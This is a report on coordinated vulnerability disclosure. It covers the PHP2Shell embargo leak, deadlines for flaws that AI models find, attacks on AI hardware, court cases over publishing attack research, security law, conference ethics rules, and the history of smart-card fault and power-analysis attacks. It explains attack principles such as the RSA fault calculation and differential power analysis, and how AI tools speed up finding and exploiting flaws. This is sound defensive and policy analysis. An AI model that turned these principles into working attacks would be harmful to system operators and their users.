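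For bugs that are still secret, the kernel team prefers to release a fix as soon as it is ready. A reporter or an affected company can ask for a delay of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to test the fix and distribute it widely. Unlike Project Zero's deadline, which starts with the report, this period starts when a robust fix exists, so it doesn't limit how long developers can take to write one.

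The rule makes sense for a project that can often merge a fix within days. It would be riskier for a company that needs months, because attackers would know where the flaw was the whole time. Withholding the reproducer helps less if an AI tool can write another from the report.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, PHP's developers had to release emergency fixes for two critical flaws after news of them leaked. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found them in August through Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models.

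*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation found one of the flaws in 2024 but stalled for months. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) adds that people thought the bugs found at that time could not be exploited. Calif built working exploits with AI assistance, so maintainers may have to re-examine old bugs they set aside as harmless.

Nearly 100 vendors eventually took part in the embargo. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that all of them kept the secret would be 13 per cent. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the embargo broke in several places on 20 October. An anonymous forum post and a screenshot of an exploit tool spread on social media, and the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws. At least one leak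 was an accident. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known about the restrictions.

PHP moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Until then, operators had only rumours to act on, which were right about the severity but wrong about much else. The most repeated advice, to turn off one setting, helped with only one of the two flaws. Many websites went offline as a precaution. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that limited access, and PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that governments across Europe took servers offline.

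Chainguard, a company that supplies secured builds of open-source software, released its fix more than six hours early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises the explanation from its chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same issue using its own software and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day.

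This is evidence of how quickly a flaw can be found again, but the rediscovery was not independent, because the company knew the program's name and that was enough of a hint. A researcher who names the product when announcing an unpublished attack may now give away much more than before, even without sharing details.

Lorenc justified the early release by saying that the flaws had taken little effort to find, that much was already public, and that attackers were reportedly using the flaws. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Barnes agreed with Adermann, arguing that somebody is always probing, so no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it. Barnes is right that the decision disrupted vendors who had waited. But by then attackers had learned from the leak where to look,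 so the remaining six hours of secrecy were worth much less than the previous weeks had been.

The record of actual attacks is mixed:

| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) |
| 21 October | The PHP security team knew of no working exploits in attackers' hands at release |
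| 26 October | A Dutch laboratory had counted more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses |
| 26 October | A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers |

The two 26 October figures come from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The researcher deliberately configured the decoy servers to make the attack easier, so his result shows that it worked within five days of the patch, but not that it worked reliably on ordinary sites. SC Media UK knew of no publicly reported break-in at a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm the connection.

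On 4 November, Tom's Hardware ran Ferreira's (2026) *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* under a headline saying that the exploit "ravages servers". Researchers had documented far less than that by late October. Whittaker attributes the lack of mass attacks to the flaws being hard to exploit and the embargo largely holding. He also thinks that the attackers Amazon saw had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws themselves, the embargo gave them more time to attack unprotected servers, while protecting everyone from other attackers.

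### Deadlines for flaws that AI models find

AI developers that look for flaws in other people's software differ on disclosure deadlines. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* (2025) left the timetable open by default, but Anthropic sets fixed deadlines. PHP2Shell is a useful test of these deadlines, although none of them applied to it. The counts in the table start from 27 August, the date Daubois gives for the security advisory.

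| Day | Date in 2026 | Event or hypothetical deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 25 September | Developers proposed a fix |
| 30 | 26 September | Anthropic's 2027 deadline for critical flaws |
| 44 | 10 October | The same deadline with Anthropic's 14-day extension |
| 52 | 18 October | Developers finished the fix |
| 55 | 21 October | PHP released the fix |
| 60 | 26 October | Project Zero's deadline from February 2027 |
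| 90 | 25 November | The customary deadline |

A strict 30-day deadline would have expired a day after the developers proposed a fix, and even the extension would have ended before they finished. They might have worked faster with less time, but the fix changed 390 files, and the version they released was still incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that a further release in November had to correct it. This case shows why Anthropic needs the exception that lets it negotiate a separate timetable for critical infrastructure.

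Anthropic's seven-day target for flaws under active exploitation depends on what counts as exploitation, which Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about. A failed attack on a decoy server and a break-in at a bank are both evidence that somebody knows about the flaw, but the break-in is far more urgent. A policy that defined exploitation in advance would leave less to argue about when a leak happens.

Shorter deadlines also work only if maintainers can keep up. The PHP Foundation temporarily hired an extra person to handle the influx of AI-assisted reports (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Many of these reports suggested useful improvements rather than identifying vulnerabilities. An AI developer would help maintainers more by sending a tested patch with each report than by only setting a deadline.

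### How far this applies to hardware

Torvalds limited his argument to findings made with standard AI tools, excluding those that require special hardware or the resources of a state. Many attacks on AI hardware require at least the chip itself. Language models speed up reading code, but not the time it takes to make a memory cell flip. The GPUThor team spent 24 hours hammering each bank of memory, and someone using an AI agent to repeat the work would still have to take measurements on a real card. However, the agent could plan the tests and run them on several rented cards at once.

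Reverse engineering may slow an imitator even more. The GPUThor team had to infer how the card's defences worked. Once a paper reports those results, nobody else has to repeat the work, even if the code stays private. Withholding the code then protects operators only until somebody else writes their own.

| Attack | What an imitator needs besides code | Probable value of withholding the code |
|---|---|---|
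| Whisper Leak | A view of the victim's network traffic | Low |
| LeftoverLocals | The ability to run a program on an affected GPU | Low |
| GPUThor | An affected card and time for measurements | Moderate, but falling as agents improve |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, an interposer and the skill to fit it | Low, because the physical work is the main obstacle |

In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known software flaws. It exploited 87 per cent of them when given the public description of each flaw and 7 per cent without it. Models have improved greatly since, as Chainguard's discovery from a basic prompt suggests, so the description probably matters less now for simple flaws.

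Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an AI agent can rebuild a hardware attack from its paper. Researchers could run one before they publish by giving an agent the draft and the card they attacked, but not their code. If the agent produced a working attack within a week, delaying the code's release by 82 days, as planned for GPUThor, would protect operators for only about a week from anyone with a similar agent and card. If the agent failed, the delay would be easier to justify until a better model came out.

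Drivers and serving software are different because an AI tool can search their code without access to the chip. The kernel's rule on AI-found bugs fits flaws in open-source GPU drivers quite well, but the documentation also suggests that a bug is probably not a security bug if nobody can test a fix because it needs rare hardware. That is reasonable for an obsolete device with few users, but not for a data-centre accelerator, which can be out of most researchers' reach and still handle requests from millions of people. For flaws in the chips themselves, the kernel project keeps a separate embargo procedure, which suits defects that its developers cannot fix in a few days.

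## What laws, courts and conferences require

Four times between 2001 and 2013, someone with a stake in a security system tried to stop researchers from publishing an attack on it. Three of the attempts disrupted a planned paper or talk, but none suppressed the work permanently. Like the GPUs that the Toronto team attacked, most of these systems were already in customers' hands and had no quick fix.

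### Four attempts to stop publication

In April 2001, Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues were about to present a paper on defeating copy protection for music. They had taken part in a contest in which an industry group invited the public to attack several such technologies. Verance, which made one of them, asked the researchers to leave out details such as frequencies. Three days later, the Recording Industry Association of America wrote that publication would break the contest's terms and that the team could face action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law against circumventing the technology that protects copyrighted works. The researchers withdrew the paper.

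The researchers then sued, asking a federal court to declare that they could publish and that the DMCA violated the right to free speech. The industry replied that it had no intention of suing them. According to EFF (2002), the digital rights group that represented the researchers, the industry also promised not to sue over a presentation at the USENIX Security conference that August. The judge dismissed the case in November because the two sides had no real dispute and he would not speculate about papers that nobody had written (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA*, 2001). By then all the disputed papers had appeared. The researchers had tried to withdraw one from a second conference, but its organisers had already burned the CDs. The ruling left open whether the DMCA applies to academic papers.

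In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a talk at DEFCON, a hacker conference, about flaws in Boston's public transport tickets. They promised "free subway rides for life" in their announcement. Five days before the talk, they met the transit authority and agreed to give it a summary of the flaws, but not their slides. The authority sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The day before the talk, a judge barred the students from sharing information that would materially help others attack the fare system. He reasoned that the talk would amount to transmitting a program that damages computers, which the CFAA prohibits.

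A second judge lifted the ban ten days later. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), he thought the CFAA probably covers sending code to a computer, not describing a flaw to an audience. He also doubted that the authority had shown the $5,000 loss the law requires. He did not have to decide whether the ban violated free speech. The authority had already made the students' slides public by attaching them to a court filing.

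One of Boston's tickets used the MIFARE Classic, an NXP chip that London's transport network also used. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands had broken the chip's security, and they told NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008, seven months before they planned to publish. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that NXP did not accept their offer to let an arbitrator decide the publication date. Instead, NXP asked a court to stop the paper. According to Out-Law, the company argued that attacks would become easy if attack software became available, and that some customers would need years to change their systems.

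On 18 July, the court refused to stop the university from publishing its findings on NXP's Mifare chip. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, and a court may restrict it only if someone has convincingly demonstrated a pressing social need. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the judge also found that the university had acted with due care, that the public had a strong interest in knowing about the flaws, and that any damage would come from NXP's production of a deficient chip, not from the paper. The paper appeared that October.

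Five years later an English court ruled the opposite way. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that lets a car recognise its key. They told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their paper at USENIX Security. Volkswagen, which used the chip, learned of the paper only in May 2013. It asked them to remove the secret algorithm from the paper and sued for breach of confidence when they refused.

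The decision depended largely on how the researchers had learned the algorithm. They had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a product that cost about €1,000 and was used to make car keys. The judge thought the claimants could probably show that the product's makers had obtained the algorithm improperly. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a note on the case, explains that he recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". On 25 June 2013 he issued an interim injunction, a temporary ban pending a full trial.

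The ban did not remove Tango Programmer from the market, so a determined thief could have repeated the team's analysis. Verdult still spoke at the conference but left out the technical details. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) published the cryptographic hash of their paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, to prove that it existed. The paper came out in August 2015 with a passage removed. King and Henderson, in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*, wrote that it was still important and relevant after two years.

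The Dutch court was right that NXP was responsible for the chip, but this does not settle whether publication would cause additional crime. The English judge took that risk more seriously, though his ban also kept car owners from learning how weak their protection was. The researchers in the two cases had also obtained their information differently. An earlier English case had allowed buyers to reverse engineer a product, so the Megamos team might have avoided the confidentiality claim by paying about €50,000 to have the chip taken apart. By the same reasoning, someone who works out a GPU's defences by measuring a purchased card faces less legal risk than someone who relies on a leaked design document.

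### The law on testing in the United States

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers named contract law most often as a legal risk, because terms of service often restrict independent testing and the reporting of results. The CFAA and the DMCA came next.

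The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits unauthorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate it merely by using their existing access for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a chatbot's terms of service is therefore less likely to be a crime than many researchers had feared. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve security. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department could withdraw it.

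The DMCA applies when researchers break encryption or another digital lock on software, such as a GPU's firmware (low-level software stored on the card). The Library of Congress exempts good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices and on systems whose owners have given permission, but it reconsiders its exemptions every three years. The exemption does not cover distributing tools for breaking the lock, so a team could be free to carry out an attack and still take a legal risk by releasing the code.

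| Test | Main legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Hammering the memory of one's own GPU | Low; the driver's licence may contain restrictions |
| Breaking the encryption on that GPU's firmware | DMCA, especially when releasing the tool |
| Reading another customer's data on a rented GPU | CFAA and the cloud company's contract |
| Sending thousands of automated questions to a chatbot | Mainly the chatbot's terms of service |

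Xiao and colleagues (2025) write in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service are better understood than they used to be and, in some respects, considerably lower. They are more concerned about fraud law, which may apply when researchers use false identities to test a service.

Some researchers still keep flaws to themselves for fear of legal action. One told Pisaniello and colleagues in an interview that a stranger had offered a large sum for a collection of unreported flaws and the researcher's silence. The interviews cannot show how many researchers keep such collections, but even a few are dangerous because criminals can steal or buy them. One lawyer said that companies that threaten a researcher often back down as soon as the researcher's lawyer replies. A university's lawyers, however, represent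 the university and may not protect the researcher.

### The law on testing in Europe

Europe has no single equivalent of the Department of Justice's policy. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of intentional unauthorised access to computer systems, but gives researchers no general exemption. Belgium created one in 2023, which lets researchers test systems without permission if they do no more than necessary, promptly notify the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and obtain the centre's agreement before publishing.

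Germany has been harsher. *Research Threats*, a list kept by the disclose.io project, describes the case of a programmer who reported a data leak at the company Modern Solution. He had reached the data using a password stored in the company's software. In September 2021, police searched his flat and took a desktop computer, five laptops and a phone. A local court rejected the case in June 2023, but a higher court revived it, and in January 2024 the local court fined him €3,000. A researcher who finds a password while examining an AI company's software would take a similar risk by trying it.

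EU law gives more protection to people who test products they own. The Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test how a program works, and a contract cannot remove that right. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 allows someone to take apart a lawfully acquired product to learn its secrets, unless they have a valid duty not to. A cloud company's terms may create such a duty for someone who rents a GPU.

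The United Kingdom, outside the EU, has its own law, the Computer Misuse Act. Pisaniello and colleagues consider the Act's definition of computer crime so broad that it appears to include much good-faith research.

### Duties on makers under the Cyber Resilience Act

These laws mainly restrict researchers, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on companies that sell digital products in the EU. It covers both hardware and software, including GPUs, servers and drivers. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that customers use only as an online service.

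Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

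Under the Act, makers have to report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's laboratory demonstration does not qualify, so NVIDIA would not have to report an attack like GPUThor unless a malicious actor used it. Makers may report other flaws voluntarily.

From 11 December 2027, makers will also have duties that cover flaws nobody has exploited. They will have to deal with known flaws without delay, publish a contact address for reports and follow a coordinated disclosure policy. A maker that finds a flaw in someone else's component will have to tell the component's maker. This should help when a flaw affects many companies, since researchers often don't know who supplied a part.

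The Act's effect is less clear when a flaw cannot be patched. Makers must publish information about a flaw once they have released a security update for it, but a flaw in a memory chip may never get one. They must also assess the risks from a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use. If a regulator decided that people foreseeably run Intel's and AMD's server processors at home, the companies could find it harder to keep attacks like TEE.fail out of scope.

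While the EU was negotiating the Act, security experts objected that governments would receive details of unfixed flaws and might let them leak or use them for spying. The final text allows the national team that first receives a report to delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances. This reduces the number of recipients, but the first team could still leak or misuse the report.

### Ethics rules at conferences

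Academic researchers also have to satisfy the conference that publishes their work. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, explain why approval from a university ethics board is not enough. These boards mostly consider the people researchers study directly, and computer security is not their main concern. In one case, researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to open-source projects to see whether the developers would notice. Neither the researchers nor their board recognised that this was an experiment on people.

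USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, now requires much more. For its 2026 conference, authors had to attest that they had done the research ethically and that their plans after publication were ethical, as IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* sets out. They also had to add an ethics appendix of up to one page. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that the appendix must analyse stakeholders, the people and organisations that the work may affect. Under the rule, which Li (2026) quotes in *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, authors must consider how the research and its publication may affect each stakeholder, now and in the future.

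For GPUThor, such a list would include NVIDIA, the large cloud companies, and cloud customers who cannot turn on error correction themselves. Those customers have the least protection, and an appendix that covered only the companies in contact with the researchers would leave them out. Reviewers for the 2027 conference will again judge each paper's ethics and wider implications, and USENIX may reject papers on ethical grounds.

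The other main venues differ mostly in detail. ACM CCS follows USENIX Security's 2026 ethics policy and tells authors that a university board's approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. IEEE S&P has a research ethics committee and gives more specific advice on timing. In its calls for papers, it has described giving vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publication as consistent with authors' ethical obligations, and has reserved longer periods for exceptional cases. By that standard, all three Toronto embargoes needed a special reason, and the lack of a patch was arguably one.

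CHES, the main conference on cryptographic hardware, invites researchers to submit the code and data behind their accepted papers for evaluation but does not require it. A team that had attacked an AI chip with a laser could therefore choose CHES partly to avoid sharing its tools.

### Sharing code without arming attackers

Conferences want authors to share artifacts, such as code and data, so that others can check their results. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share them publicly and permanently, and papers that do not comply can be rejected even after conditional acceptance. Such sharing was useful in research on GPU Rowhammer, where Hu and colleagues built on another team's published attack to learn how common the problem was.

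If an attack is still unfixed, releasing the paper's artifact may give others a working exploit. USENIX's 2026 rules ask authors to make artifacts available during review, but authors who cannot do so, then or after publication, may explain why in an "Open Science" appendix. The explanation should identify which files are dangerous and why, since the lack of a patch does not justify withholding the measurements as well.

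Review gives more people access to the attack. In the earlier illustration, each party had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret. At that rate, if 20 companies already know about a flaw, giving the code to five reviewers lowers the chance that everyone keeps the secret from 67 to 60 per cent. Some reviewers may also work for a company that makes the product under attack.

Authors can reduce this risk without asking reviewers to take the result on trust. For a Rowhammer paper, they could share the raw measurements and a program that counts bit flips on the reader's card, but withhold the part that takes over the computer. They could let a reviewer run the full attack remotely on the authors' machine, so the code never leaves it. They could also set a date for releasing the rest, as the GPUThor team did. The conference would still have to decide what to do if an author misses that date, because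 it can no longer threaten to reject the paper once it is published.

### When consequences and duties conflict

Ethics rules do not settle what researchers should do when two principles conflict. Kohno and colleagues devised simplified cases to show how such conflicts arise and analysed them in two ways. A consequentialist analysis compares the benefits and harms of each choice. A deontological analysis is based on people's duties and the rights of others, even when respecting those rights leads to a worse result.

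In one hypothetical case, researchers find a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can patch the flaw, nobody will ever exploit it, and publishing it would teach the field nothing. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life. If 10,000 patients hear about the flaw and one in a hundred has the implant removed, patients lose 1,000 years of life in total and no attacks are prevented. A consequentialist would therefore stay silent, while a deontologist would disclose the flaw because patients have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies, even if most would rather not know.

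The conflict depends on the assumption that no attack will ever happen. GPUs also have a flaw with no patch, but their owners can act on a warning, so both approaches favour telling them that the danger exists. They are more likely to disagree about publishing the working code, which improves science and helps some defenders but may lead to attacks on people who never agreed to that risk. Kohno and colleagues point out that a deontologist would also have to consider those people's rights if publication led to more attacks.

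In another case, a conference reviewer reads a confidential paper about a serious flaw in a product made by the reviewer's employer. The consequentialist analysis favours telling the employer, because doing so could protect millions of users and the harm to the authors would be much smaller. The deontological analysis favours silence, because the reviewer promised confidentiality and peer review could not work if reviewers broke that promise whenever they thought it worthwhile.

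A real reviewer would do better to start by asking the conference chairs to contact the authors. Even then, the authors may feel pressure to agree because they want the paper accepted, and a company with an employee on the committee would get a warning that its competitors would not. A conference could avoid much of this difficulty by asking anyone who submits an attack paper whether they have notified the vendor and, if not, when they will.

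Kohno and colleagues also consider several versions of an ordinary disclosure. In the basic version, both approaches favour telling the maker before the public. In a harder one, the maker would ignore the flaw and use the courts to block the paper, so an early report would leave users with neither a fix nor a warning. In another, the maker would start on a fix immediately but still sue. The Megamos researchers could not have known which version they faced, since they reported to the chip's maker and a car company sued them. If researchers expect a lawsuit, an anonymous report or a coordinator such as CERT/CC could warn the maker without making them as easy to sue.

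### Deadlines, awards and famous names

Conference dates often determine when an embargo ends. The Radboud and Megamos teams each planned to publish at a particular conference, and the GPUThor team chose the opening day of its conference to release the code. USENIX lets authors keep an accepted paper offline until the event begins, which gives vendors a little more time. A fixed date can also put useful pressure on a vendor, as Project Zero's deadline does, but the organisers choose it months in advance without knowing how long the fix will take.

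Researchers have strong reasons not to miss that date. In one scenario by Kohno and colleagues, a student needs the paper to finish a doctorate, and would lose either the degree or a job they have already accepted if there were a legal dispute. Bounties offer little compensation for waiting. Google paid $600 for GPUBreach, while a paper at a leading conference can help a researcher get a job. A supervisor who also wants the paper published is poorly placed to judge alone whether an extra month of secrecy would protect users.

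Publicity brings rewards too, and many researchers now give an attack a memorable name and its own website. A name gives operators something to search for when an attack has no CVE number, as with GPUThor and TEE.fail. But a name and a website also attract readers who never open the paper, and several news reports confused GPUThor's results when error correction was on with those when it was off. Researchers could prevent some of this confusion by stating at the top of the website which products they tested, with which settings, and what access an attacker needs.

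## How smart cards and cryptography handled new attacks

Smart-card makers faced fault attacks and side channels in the 1990s, long before anyone used them against AI hardware. A bank could not patch the circuits of a card already in a customer's wallet, much as NVIDIA cannot repair memory soldered to a GPU. The card industry responded by sharing details of attacks only within a closed group. Academic cryptographers fought for the right to publish and largely won it, but AI reopened that dispute in late 2026.

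### Bellcore's fault attack

On 26 September 1996, The New York Times reported that a flaw might let criminals counterfeit many of the electronic cash cards then in use in Europe, according to IEEE Cipher (1996), a newsletter for security researchers. The researchers who found the flaw worked at or with Bellcore, a research company for the telephone industry. The next day, Bellcore (1996) announced that it had alerted its clients, because many phone companies also used smart cards. In a press release, it presented the finding as a new threat model and listed what was at risk, including stored money, mobile phones and digital signatures.

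The attack on RSA signatures needs only one calculation error. A card that signs with RSA holds two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N. To save time, many cards calculate the signature separately for p and for q, then combine the two halves. If a fault spoils only the half for p, the faulty signature differs from the correct one by a multiple of q. The greatest common divisor of that difference and N is q. For example, if N is 77 and the correct and faulty signatures are 30 and 8, their difference is 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. Real values of N have hundreds of digits, but a computer still finds the divisor almost instantly.

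A card can protect itself by checking each signature before releasing it. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1996) hinted at this defence in the title of their technical report, *On the Importance of Checking Computations*, but the report was not available until 31 October, 35 days after the newspaper story.

Other researchers did not wait for more details from Bellcore. On 18 October, Biham and Shamir (1996), in *A new cryptanalytic attack on DES*, extended Bellcore's attack to ciphers in which both parties share one secret key. Bellcore had stated that its attack applied only to public-key systems such as RSA. Meanwhile, Bao (1996), at the National University of Singapore, complained that Bellcore's announcement was too sketchy for anyone to assess the attack properly. An overview in IEEE Cipher (1996), updated on 20 November, listed several follow-up papers, including one by Ross Anderson and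 Markus Kuhn that described a successful attack on a card already in circulation.

Bellcore's announcement therefore gave experts enough detail to start their own research but gave card makers too little to judge whether their products were at risk. Bellcore could have described the defence in September, since one sentence is enough to explain it, but that sentence would also have been a strong clue to the attack.

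### Kocher's timing and power attacks

In December 1995 Paul Kocher, a cryptography consultant in California, announced that an attacker could learn secret keys by measuring how long a device took to use them. His full paper followed in 1996. The attack works because some steps take longer for certain combinations of key and input. A designer can defeat it by mixing a secret random number into each input before the calculation and removing its effect afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows what the device is calculating. Software makers could ship this defence as an update. Kocher issued no press release, and many cryptographers had reviewed the paper before he released it, but confusion and misinterpretation still followed.

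His company, Cryptography Research, also studied power consumption. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that designers had traditionally assumed a device exposed nothing beyond its specified inputs and outputs.

In differential power analysis, the attacker records the card's power use during many encryptions, guesses a small part of the key, and uses the guess to predict one bit inside each calculation. The attacker then sorts the recordings by whether that bit should be 0 or 1 and compares the averages of the two groups. If the guess is right, the averages differ at the moment when the card handles that bit; otherwise the sorting is effectively random and they look alike. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so a countermeasure that makes the signal ten times weaker forces the attacker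 to collect about 100 times as many. Recording equipment fast enough for the task cost less than $400 in the late 1990s.

Kocher's company handled this disclosure very differently from Bellcore. According to SecureIDNews' *A new license fee for every smart card?*, it first showed the attack to Visa, the electronic cash company Mondex and others. These customers brought in their chip and card suppliers, who signed non-disclosure agreements and learned how to reduce the leak. In a statement that introduces Rambus' *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis and Related Attacks*, Cryptography Research said it had worked privately with card vendors for a year and a half. That is more than twice as long as the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre.

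Involving the chip makers' customers, such as Visa, solved a problem that the TEE.fail team later faced. A chip maker can tell an unknown researcher that an attack is out of scope, but it is much harder to say that to a major customer.

The long wait did not protect the cards already on sale. When Kocher (1998) announced the attack publicly in June 1998, he wrote that his team had tested many smart cards and found all of them vulnerable. He did not believe any card on the market was immune. He published a summary of the method and told readers they could discuss it with anyone.

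Makers then built countermeasures into new cards. A card can split each secret value into random pieces, so that the power used to process any one piece reveals nothing about the whole. It can also add noise to its power use, or change keys so often that an attacker never records enough power measurements for any one key. Banks replaced vulnerable cards as they expired, which took a few years but required no recall.

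Cryptography Research also patented its defences. One of its patents, *Differential power analysis method and apparatus*, goes back to a provisional application filed on 3 June 1998, days before the public announcement. The company had told suppliers during the private demonstrations that it would later seek licence fees, and it announced a series of granted patents in April 2004.

The patents let the finder earn money from hardware research, which bounties rarely do. But card makers also had to pay the patents' owner for protection against an attack that the owner had publicised. A finder in this position profits when customers are frightened, and a maker that cannot afford the licence may leave the defence out.

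### A closed group for sharing attacks

Banks and governments needed to know whether the new cards resisted these attacks. Many relied on the Common Criteria, an international standard under which a laboratory tests a product and a certification body issues a certificate. The standard was too vague about physical attacks, so European certification authorities wrote more detailed guidance for smart cards.

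Much of that guidance comes from the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). JIL stands for Joint Interpretation Library, the documents in which the authorities agree how to apply the Common Criteria. JHAS brings together chip and card makers, laboratories and certifiers. Members describe new attacks to one another in private, sometimes long before an academic paper appears, and agree how difficult each one is. Laboratories then try the attacks on the products they evaluate. Makers in the group can start work on a defence before their next chip reaches the laboratory.

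The catalogue of attacks is confidential, but the method for rating them is public. Common Criteria published it in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), with contributions from French and German government agencies, among others. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) updated the method, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now publishes a version for the European certification scheme, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025).

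Smart cards accounted for 52 per cent of all Common Criteria certificates since 1999 and 98 per cent of those at the highest level of vulnerability testing, according to figures that Slegers presented at a certification conference. The method may also spread through EU product law. A draft standard for smart-card platforms, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), supports the Cyber Resilience Act and uses the two highest levels of attacker.

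### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators give an attack points for everything that makes it difficult. They score six factors:

- **Time:** how long the attacker has to work, from less than an hour to more than a month.
- **Expertise:** whether the work needs a layman, a proficient technician, an expert or experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge of the target:** whether public documents are enough or the attacker needs secret design files.
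- **Access:** how many devices the attacker needs, since physical attacks often destroy some.
- **Equipment:** whether standard tools are enough or the attacker needs specialised or custom-built ones.
- **Open samples:** how hard it is to get a device that the attacker can practise on, for example one with known keys.

They score most of these factors twice. The identification score covers the work of finding the attack and making it succeed for the first time. The exploitation score covers repeating it on another device, assuming the attacker has step-by-step instructions from whoever found it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips that uses the JHAS method, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases.

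Evaluators add both scores and compare the total with fixed thresholds. A product gets no rating if an attack worth 15 points or fewer can break it. If the easiest successful attack is worth 16 to 20 points, the product counts as resistant to attackers with "basic" potential. The next levels are enhanced-basic (21 to 24), moderate (25 to 30) and high (31 or more).

The table applies the method to a memory-bus attack on an AI server, loosely modelled on TEE.fail. It is an illustration, not an official rating. The points come from the 2013 edition, and a real evaluation would use the current edition and the confidential guidance.

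| Factor | Assumption | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month to develop, under a day to repeat | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | An expert to develop, a proficient technician to repeat | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public documents | 0 | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 servers | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: a logic analyser and an interposer | 3 | 4 |
| Open samples | Anyone can buy the same server and control it | 0 | Not scored |
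| Total | | 13 | 9 |

The total is 22, so on these assumptions the server would resist an enhanced-basic attacker but not a moderate one. The result depends on judgement. If the technician could repeat the attack in under an hour, the total would fall to 19 and the server would resist only a basic attacker. If finding the attack took experts in several fields, the total would rise to 24, still well below the 31 points expected of a bank card.

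Splitting the score also helps a researcher decide how much to publish. Suppose a detailed paper with code let a proficient reader set up the attack within a week. The identification score would fall from 13 to 7, and the total from 22 to 16. The exploitation score would barely change, because it already assumes that the attacker has instructions. When an attack is hard to find but easy to repeat, the instructions are what most attackers lack, so the case for delaying their publication is stronger.

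### What secrecy buys, and what it hides

Long embargoes are workable because the group is closed and its members deal with one another for years. A company that leaked or ignored an attack would damage its standing with the laboratories and certifiers it depends on. The group also shares a scale for rating attacks. A maker and a laboratory can disagree about whether an attack needs an expert, but they cannot easily dismiss it as unrealistic when the rating method already defines which attacks are in scope.

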